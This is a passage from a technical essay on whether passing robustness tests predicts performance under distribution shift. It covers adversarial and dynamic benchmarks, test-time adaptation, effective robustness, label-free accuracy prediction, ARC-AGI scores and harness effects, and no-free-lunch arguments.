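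*Adversarial NLI* (2019) applied this to natural language inference, where a system reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither. In the first round, annotators wrote statements to fool a BERT model trained on two existing datasets, SNLI and MNLI. For the second round, the researchers used new passages and trained a stronger model, RoBERTa, on those datasets, another dataset and the first round's items. They trained several versions and picked one at random for each turn, so that annotators could not just exploit one model's quirks. Other people checked the items that had fooled the model, since a correct answer would be counted as an error if the item's label was wrong.

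*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public website with four language tasks. An annotator tries to find an example that the target model will misclassify but another person will not. *Adversarial NLI* had two or more annotators verify an example and recorded how many attempts each verified example took. If skilled people need many more attempts to fool a new model than an old one, that is evidence of progress against a broad range of the shortcuts that people can find by trying.

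The items are less useful for comparing models. Suppose models A and B each err on 10% of ordinary questions, and their errors are independent. On a set of questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although neither model is better. If B passes, it doesn't share A's weaknesses, but it may have as many of its own. Neither score estimates how often the model errs in use, because annotators were looking for errors.

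A test made up only of difficult items can also leave out ordinary ones that a learner still needs to get right. *Dynaboard* (2021), the evaluation service for Dynabench, partly avoids this by scoring natural language inference models on the three rounds of *Adversarial NLI* and on the ordinary SNLI and MNLI test sets.

### How much repeated rounds can improve a classifier

It would be natural to expect that a model would keep improving as long as people kept finding its mistakes. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, prove that it need not. In their model, developers can always train a classifier with error at most ε on the data they have. Each round has three steps:

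1. Developers fit a classifier to the current data.
2. Annotators find the cases, out of all those of interest, that the classifier gets wrong.
3. The organiser makes the next round's data by mixing the original data with every batch of mistakes so far, in equal parts.

The final classifier is a majority vote among the classifiers from all the rounds. Shirali and colleagues assume at first that some classifier makes no mistakes, that annotators find the current classifier's mistakes perfectly, and that the original data match the cases of interest.

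If ε were zero, no classifier would repeat a mistake that annotators had already found. At most one of three classifiers would be wrong on any case, so the vote would always be right.

- The first classifier errs on at most ε of all cases.
- The second trains on a mixture that is half original data and half the first classifier's mistakes. Its error on the whole mixture is at most ε, so its error on either half is at most 2ε. Both classifiers are therefore wrong on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of all cases.
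- The third trains on three equal parts, so its error on each is at most 3ε. It shares at most 3ε × ε = 3ε² with the first classifier and 3ε × 2ε = 6ε² with the second.

The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, which happens in at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε² of all cases. If ε is 2%, three rounds guarantee an error of at most 0.44%. If ε is above about 9%, the guarantee is no better than the one developers started with. When the original data differ from the cases of interest, the bound has an extra term that grows with the difference.

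#### Why more rounds need not help

To show that further rounds may achieve little, Shirali and colleagues construct a sequence of classifiers that all share a few mistakes. If ε is 2% and there are a million equally likely cases, each classifier errs on 5,000 of them. Of those mistakes, 50 are the same every time and the other 4,950 are new.

Annotators find the 50 cases, but these cases make up only 1% of each batch of mistakes. The next classifier can get them all wrong again and have an error of only 1% on every earlier batch and 0.5% on the original data. This is well below the 2% that the model allows, so developers don't have to fix them. After 100 rounds, the construction starts to reuse old sets of mistakes. By then there are so many batches that some batch has at most 1% of the weight in the mixture, and a classifier can get that whole batch wrong again without exceeding the allowed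 error.

Since every classifier is wrong on the 50 cases, no weighting of the votes corrects them. The error stays at or above ε²/8, or 0.005% here, however many rounds there are. The result applies when the available classifiers are flexible enough, and it describes the worst possible sequence, which developers may not encounter. Since 11ε² is 88 times ε²/8, later rounds could still cut the error considerably, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that it will keep falling towards zero.

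Simulations suggest that the problem can also occur with real data. Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 photographs and 50 times on SNLI sentence pairs, using small networks and only examples that an initial network had classified correctly. Zero error was therefore possible, but the votes did not reach it. On CIFAR-10, the vote's error at round 4 barely predicted its error at round 25 (a correlation of 0.18, not statistically significant). The error at round 25 correlated more strongly (0.46) with how closely the early classifiers' shared mistakes resembled the construction.

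#### Random labels and two-level designs

Label noise makes this problem worse. Suppose 10% of cases have random labels, perhaps because annotators disagree about them, and ε is still 2%. The first classifier will get half of the noisy cases wrong, which is 5% of all cases, and at most another 2% wrong among the rest. Noise therefore accounts for at least 71% of its mistakes. When the next round mixes these mistakes equally with the original data, at least 41% of its data have random labels. Developers then put much of their effort into cases that no classifier can get right, and performance on ordinary cases may fall. Having other people check new items, as *Adversarial NLI* did, should reduce this problem.

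Shirali and colleagues also analyse a two-level design that gives a stronger guarantee. The organiser runs three ordinary rounds and combines their classifiers into one vote. Annotators look for examples that this vote misclassifies. The organiser adds those examples to the original data and runs another three rounds. A third block of three rounds starts from the original data plus the examples that either earlier vote misclassified. The final classifier takes the majority of the three blocks' votes.

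Each block's vote has an error of order ε² on all cases, but a later vote is only guaranteed an error of order ε on the cases an earlier vote got wrong. Two votes are therefore both wrong on a share of order ε × ε² = ε³ of all cases. This share would be of order ε⁴ if the later vote's error on those cases were also of order ε². Shirali and colleagues prove that this design can't guarantee a final error of smaller order than ε³.

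Their upper bound is 543ε³ when the original data match the cases of interest. With ε at 1%, this is 0.054%, about half of the 0.11% that three ordinary rounds guarantee. At 2% the two guarantees are almost equal, and at 5% the two-level guarantee is worse. The organiser also needs nine rounds, run one after another, because teams working at the same time might keep finding the same mistakes.

The theory covers the error of the classifier the process produces, but not how confident an observer should be after seeing a classifier pass several rounds. To judge that, the observer would still need to freeze the final vote and score it on a fresh random sample of the cases she cares about.

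### Long sequences for learners that adapt in use

Some learners keep adapting after deployment without labels. A common method, Tent, adjusts a network so that it becomes more confident in its answers to each new batch of images. This often helps with an unfamiliar corruption, but the network can also become more confident in wrong answers, and later updates then build on those errors.

Researchers first tested such methods on one ImageNet-C corruption at a time, restarting from the original network for each. They then joined the 15 corruptions at full severity into one sequence and let the network keep adapting throughout. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found that this sequence was too short and uneven. Accuracy varied so much from one corruption to the next that the variation could hide a gradual decline. They made new sequences of 7.5 million images each, ten times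 as long.

Each image in these sequences has two corruptions. The designers increase one in small steps while decreasing the other, then move on to the next pair. Motion blur, for example, might gradually give way to noise. To keep the difficulty steady, they first measured an ordinary network's accuracy on each combination of corruptions and severities, using more than 463 million corrupted images. They then ordered the combinations so that the network's accuracy stayed near 34%, 17% or 2% throughout a sequence. They made 27 sequences, using three speeds and three orders of corruptions at each of the three difficulties.

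| Accuracy (%) | Short sequence | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard | Average over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 | 20.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 19.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 | 35.5 |
| Periodic resetting | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 | 37.9 |

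(The average includes a second short sequence, with a different set of corruptions.)

ETA, which ignores uncertain and repetitive images, more than doubled the unadapted network's accuracy on the short sequence, with no sign of trouble. On the long sequences of medium difficulty, it averaged 1.1%, against 17.3% for the unadapted network. An evaluator who ran only the short sequence, even in many different orders, would have passed a learner whose accuracy later collapsed. EATA, which also penalises large changes to the network's weights, did much better. But when the network was a vision transformer, EATA also did worse than the unadapted version on the medium sequences, scoring 38.5% against 42.0%.

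The order and speed of the shifts can also matter a great deal. Another method, SLR, averaged 22.2% on the nine easy sequences with a standard deviation of 18.4 points, so testing it on only one sequence could have made it look either good or useless.

A deliberately simple method had the best average. Press and colleagues adapted the model as ETA does but restored the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. They chose that interval using four corruptions that were not in the main tests, and accuracy on those four hardly changed between intervals of 1,000 and 2,000 batches.

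Resetting also makes a pass easier to interpret. It splits 7.5 million images into about 117 shorter trials, each starting from the same weights. If the learner does well in those trials, there is good reason to expect it to do well in later ones under similar conditions. Without resetting, the images form one long trial in which the learner never returns to an earlier state, and a good result at the end doesn't show how it will perform after another million images. Resetting doesn't guarantee a pass, however. On the hard sequences, one transformer scored 8.0% with resetting and 9.3% with no adaptation.

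In a September 2026 follow-up, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues show how easily a longer test can overturn a result. Many adaptive methods use two copies of the network. A "teacher" guides a "student" as it learns from each batch, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Researchers have often assumed that this average keeps the student stable. Sójka, Masana and colleagues argue that it only delays the decline, because the teacher gradually absorbs the student's errors. At each step the teacher keeps a share β of its old weights and takes the rest from the student, so after *n* steps the original weights have a share of β^*n*. With the usual β of 0.999, that share is under 1% after 5,000 steps. With a β of 0.9999, it is still 61% after 5,000 steps but under 1% after 50,000.

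Sójka and colleagues compared a fixed teacher with one that changes, using four methods, five long benchmarks and two batch sizes. They made most of the benchmarks by repeating a standard sequence 20 times. The methods ended at least a point below the unadapted network in 21 of 40 comparisons with the changing teacher, but in only three with the fixed one.

Freezing the teacher can also reduce accuracy substantially. On the repeated ImageNet-C sequence with batches of 64, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. Sójka and colleagues also gave CoTTA a slowly moving teacher, with β at 0.9999. This version did better than the frozen one over 20 repetitions but much worse over 100, so an evaluator who stopped at 20 would have chosen the wrong version for the longer run. Periodic resetting again had the best average accuracy of all the methods with batches of 64, at 53.3%, though not with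 batches of 10.

A test series of any fixed length can be too short for a learner that can drift indefinitely. If a network will adapt for a year, the evaluator needs either a series that covers as many updates as the network will make in that year or a limit on how much the network can change from the tested version.

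## Whether passing one test has predicted passing the next

Passing one test is better evidence about untested shifts if learners that do well on one shift tend to do well on others. Researchers have checked this by scoring many learners on many shifts. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2023 and covers image classifiers that are now old. The most prominent recent case is ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests whose third version set language models a new kind of task.

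### Effective robustness

Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary photographs to 75% on shifted ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second network scores higher on the shifted photographs, but it was also more accurate to begin with. Taori, Dave and colleagues use this example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) to argue that researchers should separate robustness from general accuracy. A method that improves both scores may only have made the classifier more accurate in general.

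To find out what shifted score to expect, they took 78 ImageNet networks with no special robustness training and fitted a line relating shifted accuracy to in-distribution accuracy, after rescaling both. If β(*x*) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a network with in-distribution accuracy *x*, the effective robustness of a network *f* is

ρ(*f*) = acc_shifted(*f*) − β(acc_in-distribution(*f*))

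A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero. If the line predicted 62% at 80% in-distribution accuracy and 76% at 90%, the first network in the example would have an effective robustness of 13 points and the second would have zero.

A network can have high effective robustness and still be more likely to fail a test. Some developers train networks on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to mislead a classifier. Taori and colleagues tested such networks on video, counting the worst prediction among neighbouring frames, and found an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset. But adversarial training also makes networks less accurate in general. ResNet-50 networks trained this way averaged 8.5 points lower accuracy on the shifted frames than the same design without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues call this comparison relative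 robustness, and want a useful method to improve both measures. Relative robustness matters more for passing a test, because the threshold applies to the error itself.

### From altered images to unaltered ones

An evaluator can generate millions of foggy or noisy images, but has to collect photographs of real changes one at a time. Taori and colleagues therefore tested whether artificial shifts could substitute for natural ones by scoring 204 networks under 213 conditions.

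In-distribution accuracy predicted accuracy on the natural shifts well, as in other studies of accuracy on the line, and the artificial tests added little to that prediction. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. The correlation for corruptions may be low partly because there was little variation to predict, since even the best of the more accurate networks had an effective robustness of only about 2 points on ImageNet-V2. Still, several networks that did far better than expected on the artificial tests gained little or nothing on ImageNet-V2.

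Scores on some corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted scores on the natural dataset shifts better than the average over all corruptions did. Yet networks trained on images with altered brightness had no substantial effective robustness on those shifts. One score can therefore predict another even if training to raise the first does little to improve the second.

Training on much larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help reliably. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNet-V2, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23 points.

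### Three passes and a failure in France

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that results on artificial tests do little to predict results on natural shifts. They collected 1,000 photographs that were blurred when taken, and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They also tested networks on the renditions in ImageNet-R and on shopfronts from Google Street View. The shopfront networks were trained on pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each shopfront test changed only the camera, the year or the country.

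| Error (%) | ImageNet-R | Shopfronts, no shift | Older camera | 2017 | 2018 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 63.9 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.7 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 59.1 |

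With a threshold of 30% error, the plainly trained network passes the tests on photographs from the older camera and from both earlier years, then fails the fourth by getting 56.7% of the French shopfronts wrong. If the four tests had been random draws from one population, Laplace's rule would have given a 20% chance of failure after three passes. But the three tests it passed involved hardly any visible shift. Hendrycks and colleagues found no consistent sign of the camera or the year in the photographs, whereas French buildings and shopfronts looked noticeably different.

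The methods that helped most on ImageNet-R did not help on photographs of shopfronts in France. DeepAugment, which distorts training images by running them through a deliberately damaged neural network, cut the error on ImageNet-R by 6.1 points. It did worse than plain training on every shopfront test, including by 2.4 points in France. In further tests on photographs of clothing, changes in size, viewpoint and zoom hurt every network, and methods mostly improved scores on the shifted photographs only as much as on ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that helped consistently across all their datasets.

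The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also tested DeepAugment combined with AugMix on ImageNet-R, and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Both sets of results fit the finding that augmentations help most on corruptions they resemble. Altering the texture and sharpness of training images helped with blurred photographs and paintings, which differ from ordinary photographs in the same ways. It helped much less with rebuilt test sets or images from a new country.

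Wiles and colleagues, who controlled the shifts more closely, also found that the best method depended on the shift and the dataset. When a feature was misleadingly correlated with the label in training, the most consistent method used a neural network to redraw training images with a different value of that feature. When some groups were merely rare in training, pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent. When test images had feature values absent from training, pretraining did best on four datasets of simple objects, but not on the tumour patches or the wildlife photographs. Randomly changing colours was essential on two of the simple datasets but harmful on the tumour patches.

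Generalisation depended even on which attribute was the label. On a dataset of coloured shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not to unseen colours when the task was to name the shape.

### A little more of the same shift

One might expect results to carry over better between two strengths of the same shift than between different shifts. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, tested this by adding random noise to handwritten digits at ten evenly spaced levels. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with the lowest level of noise, using plain training and more than 20 methods for generalising to new domains. For each method, they took the best three of 20 networks at level 4 and scored them at levels 5 and 6.

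| Accuracy (%) | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, plain training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50, plain training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, SD | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |

With a threshold of 20% error, the small network trained with CAD passes comfortably at level 4 and fails at level 5. Its error is slightly lower than Mixup's at level 4 but more than ten points higher at level 6. For the larger ResNet-50, plain training and SD have almost the same error at level 4 but differ by 22 points at level 6. A developer also can't conclude that Mixup is the method to use against strong noise, because it did very badly with the larger network.

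Heat maps of what the networks responded to suggest an explanation. Plainly trained networks relied on small local details of the digits, while those trained with CAD relied more on overall shape. Moderate noise leaves enough local detail for the plainly trained networks to work, but slightly stronger noise does not. An evaluator who tests only up to level 4 cannot tell how much more noise would make them fail.

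Doing well on both clean and strongly shifted images did not guarantee doing well on mildly shifted ones either. Li and colleagues trained some networks on clean images together with strongly shifted ones. When the shift was noise, these networks also coped with milder levels. When it was rotation, networks trained on both upright and steeply rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated digits than networks trained on upright digits alone.

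Li and colleagues also tested whether CLIP, which does well on sketches and renditions, does well on noisy digits. They kept OpenAI's network fixed and trained only a new final layer on clean digits. It matched a network trained from scratch on clean digits, but at the lowest level of noise it fell more than 40 points behind in one of the two designs tested. On rotated digits, which are probably closer to CLIP's training images, it was slightly worse than the network trained from scratch at mild and moderate angles and much better at steep ones.

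These tasks were small and artificial, and noise strong enough to hide a digit is an extreme shift. But they show that an evaluator should measure accuracy at several strengths of shift, including some stronger than those expected in use.

### Held-out shifts as a guide to others

The best evidence that results carry over comes from Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They collected 36 image datasets covering ten tasks. The datasets for a task shared labels but differed in other ways, for instance in whether they contained photographs or sketches. The team took nine kinds of network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned more than 31,000 copies on single datasets, and scored each copy on the other datasets for the same task. This gave 172 pairs of a training dataset and a shifted one.

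For each pair, Wenzel and colleagues looked for the best predictor of how the networks would rank on the shifted dataset. Among measurements that needed only the training dataset, in-distribution accuracy was best, but average accuracy on the task's other shifted datasets was better. To check that this wasn't just because accurate networks do well everywhere, they predicted each network's shifted accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy, then tried to predict the error in that prediction. Results on the other shifted datasets still helped considerably, while results on artificially corrupted images helped little.

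A separate statistical analysis, designed to find a few underlying factors that would account for all the scores, suggests why. A single factor accounted for most of the variation in accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and adversarially altered images, while accuracy on the naturally shifted datasets also depended on a second factor. Adding corruption tests to an ordinary test therefore largely measures the same thing again.

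Wenzel and colleagues recommend that anyone worried about distribution shifts focus on held-out shifted data. This is good support for testing at several hospitals before selling to another, but that support has three limits.

The evidence is more about how networks rank than whether they pass. Of the nine kinds of network, the best had an average error of 10.1% without a shift and 36.4% with one, and the worst had 14.5% and 44.3%. The nine ranked in almost the same order in both conditions, but if passing meant an average error below 20%, all nine would pass without the shift and fail with it.

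The predictions also stayed within one family. Wenzel and colleagues used accuracy on sketches and clip art to predict accuracy on paintings, and all three came from one collection of styles. Their result supports the claim that accuracy on some tests predicts accuracy on others in the same family, but it does not test whether this holds beyond the family.

When networks had nearly identical in-distribution accuracy, which one did best under the shift seemed largely random from pair to pair. That fits Zaveri's later finding that favouring settings that did well across held-out domains worked no better than ordinary validation. Zaveri was choosing among settings for one type of network, whereas Wenzel and colleagues compared nine types, some trained on only ten examples per class. Large differences in quality probably show up on almost any test, but small ones may not carry over from one test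 to another.

### Predicting shifted accuracy without labels

A hospital that wants to try a classifier may have thousands of its own slides but no labels for them. Several methods use such unlabelled data to predict how well a learner will do. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models.

Two of the better methods are average thresholded confidence (ATC) and agreement. ATC sets a confidence threshold using labelled data without a shift, then predicts that the model's accuracy on new inputs will equal the share on which its confidence is above that threshold. The agreement method uses how often different models give the same answer, because on many shifts, models that agree more are also more accurate. Yu and colleagues measured the correlation between each method's ranking of the models and their true ranking,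 where 1 is a perfect match, and counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid) | −0.10 | 0.65 | 3 |
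| New wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour patches, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Success on one shift was a poor guide to success on the next, even for methods with good overall records. The agreement method was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and ATC on 19. But ATC ranked 109 ImageNet networks almost perfectly on the rebuilt test set and no better than chance on video frames. On the tumour patches, the agreement method tended to rank worse networks above better ones.

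Earlier studies had mostly tried these methods on artificial corruptions, where they do best. They do worst on the three datasets that test models on the group a shortcut hurts most. On CelebA, for example, networks that use gender as a shortcut confidently classify blond men as not blond, so a method that relies on confidence will wrongly predict that they are right. Yu and colleagues found further support for this explanation by ranking models separately on each object category in PACS, where no correlation like the one between gender and hair colour was involved. The five methods they tried then averaged between 0.64 and 0.79. The predictions are thus least reliable when a learner depends on a shortcut, which is when an evaluator most needs to be warned.

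Only two of the 29 datasets contain text, and both involve classifying short passages. They provide little evidence about present-day language models, which developers use for a much wider range of tasks.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a stricter standard than success on a new distribution. He calls it developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the learner nor its developer has met before. A developer who knows what kind of task to expect can build the skill into the learner, or train it on so many similar tasks that it needs little ability to deal with new ones. Keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent this if the developer knows their type.

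Chollet designed the first version of ARC-AGI with this standard in mind. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the learner has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The second version has harder tasks in the same format. The third replaces the grids with turn-based games without instructions, so the learner has to play to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. ARC Prize, which runs the series, describes the first two versions in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* as tests of passive intelligence and the third as a test of adapting on the fly.

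Two recent models have scores on more than one version.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize verified the scores for Opus 5, an Anthropic model. Astra's scores on the first two versions come from a table in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, and its scores on the third come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

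Under the Standard harness, near-perfect scores on the first version did not predict near-perfect scores on the third. But the percentages measure different things. The earlier versions count tasks solved, while the third also measures how many actions the learner needed compared with the median for people who completed the same level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on this measure. Opus 5's 30.16% looks much less like a collapse when compared with that estimate than with 97.5%.

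### What the model could remember

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. It also determines what the model can remember from one move to the next, so it affects how the model adapts and is part of the learner.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the test harness affected the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it with a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with its reasoning retained and long histories summarised instead of cut. Without any change to the model, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output text.

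ARC Prize later tested Astra both ways on games it does not fully publish. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than without it at the highest.

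The technology news site also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, a comparison its own launch coverage had made. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

The appropriate harness depends on the claim. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare models, because every provider gets the same minimal interface, and believes that a future general intelligence should succeed with it. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings in its products, because people rely on them. A customer who uses Astra through those products has good reason to prefer the Provider Adapter score. But if she runs the model in her own software, which may discard its reasoning, she can't tell from that score how well it will do.

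Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95%. The company ran that test itself, and the result is comparable with the official 30.16% only if both tests used the same games and scoring.

### Fitting to the old tests or a harder new one

The drop between versions has two main explanations. One is that developers had fitted their models to the earlier tests. The grid format had been public for years, and developers could generate as many similar puzzles as they liked. Models trained on those puzzles would do well on both grid versions and badly on games, as Opus 5 did. The later improvement on the games also fits this explanation, because developers could play the public games, read how the scoring worked and train on games of the same kind. OpenAI had studied the public games closely by July 2026, before it released Astra, so Astra's September score did not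 test how it copes with something its developer had never seen.

Weak evidence also suggests that results on the public games predict results on the other games imperfectly. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially. ARC Prize reports that one leading entrant in a contest on the third version found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. But this could happen without any fitting to the public games if the other games were harder.

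The alternative explanation is that the third version requires more abilities. A model can see everything it needs for a grid puzzle at once, whereas in a game it has to explore, choose a goal, plan and remember what it has learned. The harness experiments support this, because giving Sol back its own reasoning nearly tripled its score, which should not have happened if it had scored badly only because its training was too narrow. Even then, Sol reached only 38.3%, so the harness doesn't account for the whole shortfall.

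Astra's results are better evidence of broad ability. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games, but says this was wrong for the best models. It also observed Astra inventing a compact notation for each game's rules and objects. ARC Prize calls the results meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

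The rapid improvement is weaker evidence of broad ability than it seems, because training on similar tasks would also produce it. OpenAI's successive models GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7%. On the second version, the best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24% on the private tasks, though under a strict limit on computing cost, and OpenAI reports 95.0% for Astra.

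Scores can also rise quickly just because a test was set slightly beyond what current models can do. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, and that among more accurate networks, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. On Swag, a test of common-sense inference that its creators had filtered in a similar way, the best score rose from 59% to 86% in two months. ARC Prize calibrated its games on people and did not filter them against a particular model, so they are only loosely comparable to these tests.

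The harness experiments are evidence that fitting doesn't fully explain the low early scores. They don't show whether Astra later did so well because it is good at unfamiliar tasks in general or because its training included similar games.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to freeze a model and its harness before anyone announces the format of the next benchmark version, then score them on that version when it comes out. A high score would be strong evidence of developer-aware generalisation, but a low score would be ambiguous because the new version might again be harder as well as unfamiliar.

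An evaluator could remove that ambiguity with a matched pair of suites, like Mintun and colleagues' familiar and unfamiliar corruptions. One set of games would follow the style of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and the other would use an unpublished style. The two sets would have to be equally difficult for people new to both and require the same amount of exploration and memory. If a frozen model then did much worse on the unpublished style, the likely reason would be fitting to the public style.

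An evaluator could also apply the idea of effective robustness to ARC-AGI-3. They would take models whose training ended before it appeared and fit a line relating their scores on its games to their scores on other unfamiliar interactive tasks. Later models that scored well above this line would have improved on ARC-AGI-3 by more than their progress on the other tasks would predict. The older models score so close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 that the evaluator would need to add easier levels to get a useful line.

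Developers could run the most informative experiment by training two copies of a model, one without any ARC-like games or puzzles in its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they removed paintings and sketches from CLIP's training images. If the copy without the games lost most of its ARC-AGI-3 score but little on other tests, training on similar games would explain the result. If it lost almost nothing, the case for broad ability would be much stronger.

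## Conditions that cannot be tested before use

The experiments proposed for ARC-AGI would all add another test, but evaluators can't test every condition a learner may meet. Some conditions don't exist yet, such as slides from a future scanner. Others arise from the learner's own use. As self-driving cars become common, for example, the traffic around them changes, and earlier test drives can't include that traffic. And some tests would be too dangerous, such as giving a system control of a real power grid to find out whether it would black out a city.

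Claims about such conditions are usually beyond-family claims, and a sceptic can argue against them in three steps.

1. A record of passes is evidence about the population of shifts that the tests sample. The bound on the failure share applies only there.
2. The conditions of use may lie outside that population.
3. Nothing in the record determines how the learner performs outside it. Without an assumption that links the two, no number of passes supports the claim.

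### The no-free-lunch argument

The third step is a counting argument. Suppose a learner has passed every test so far and now faces ten new yes/no questions, which have 2^10, or 1,024, possible answer keys. If nothing links the new questions to the old ones, so that every key is equally likely, the learner will get five right on average. It will get at least eight right under only 56 of the 1,024 keys. These figures are the same however many earlier tests the learner passed, even if it passed none. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

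Albuquerque and colleagues argue more directly that, for any fixed learner, someone can define a distribution on which it does badly. One way is to collect inputs that it gets wrong. They conclude that developers have to assume something about the test domains, and their main theorem shows what. It bounds the error in a new domain by the sum of four terms:

- a weighted average of the learner's errors in the training domains;
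- the distance between the new domain's inputs and the nearest mixture of training domains;
- the largest distance between any two training domains;
- the average disagreement between the new domain's labels and those that the training domains' labelling rules would give.

An evaluator can estimate the third term from the training data. Estimating the second requires inputs from the new domain, and estimating the fourth requires labels as well. If the domain lies in the future, she has neither inputs nor labels, so she has to assume that the second and fourth terms are small.

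The no-free-lunch argument shows that generalisation requires an assumption, but not that all assumptions are equally doubtful. Treating every possible set of correct answers as equally likely would also make it impossible to learn from experience that bread is safe to eat. Arjovsky describes the practical task as finding assumptions that are close enough to true in real problems and strong enough to improve generalisation.

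### What a static benchmark can show

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They believe that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and argue as part of their case that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score shows only that a model makes few errors on that distribution. In their view, the conditions of use will always differ from the training data because human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic. A static benchmark therefore "cannot, by construction" show that a model will perform well when the distribution shifts.

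A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith describe a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5%. Similarly, a classifier's results at a hundred hospitals this year may differ from its results at one hospital over many years.

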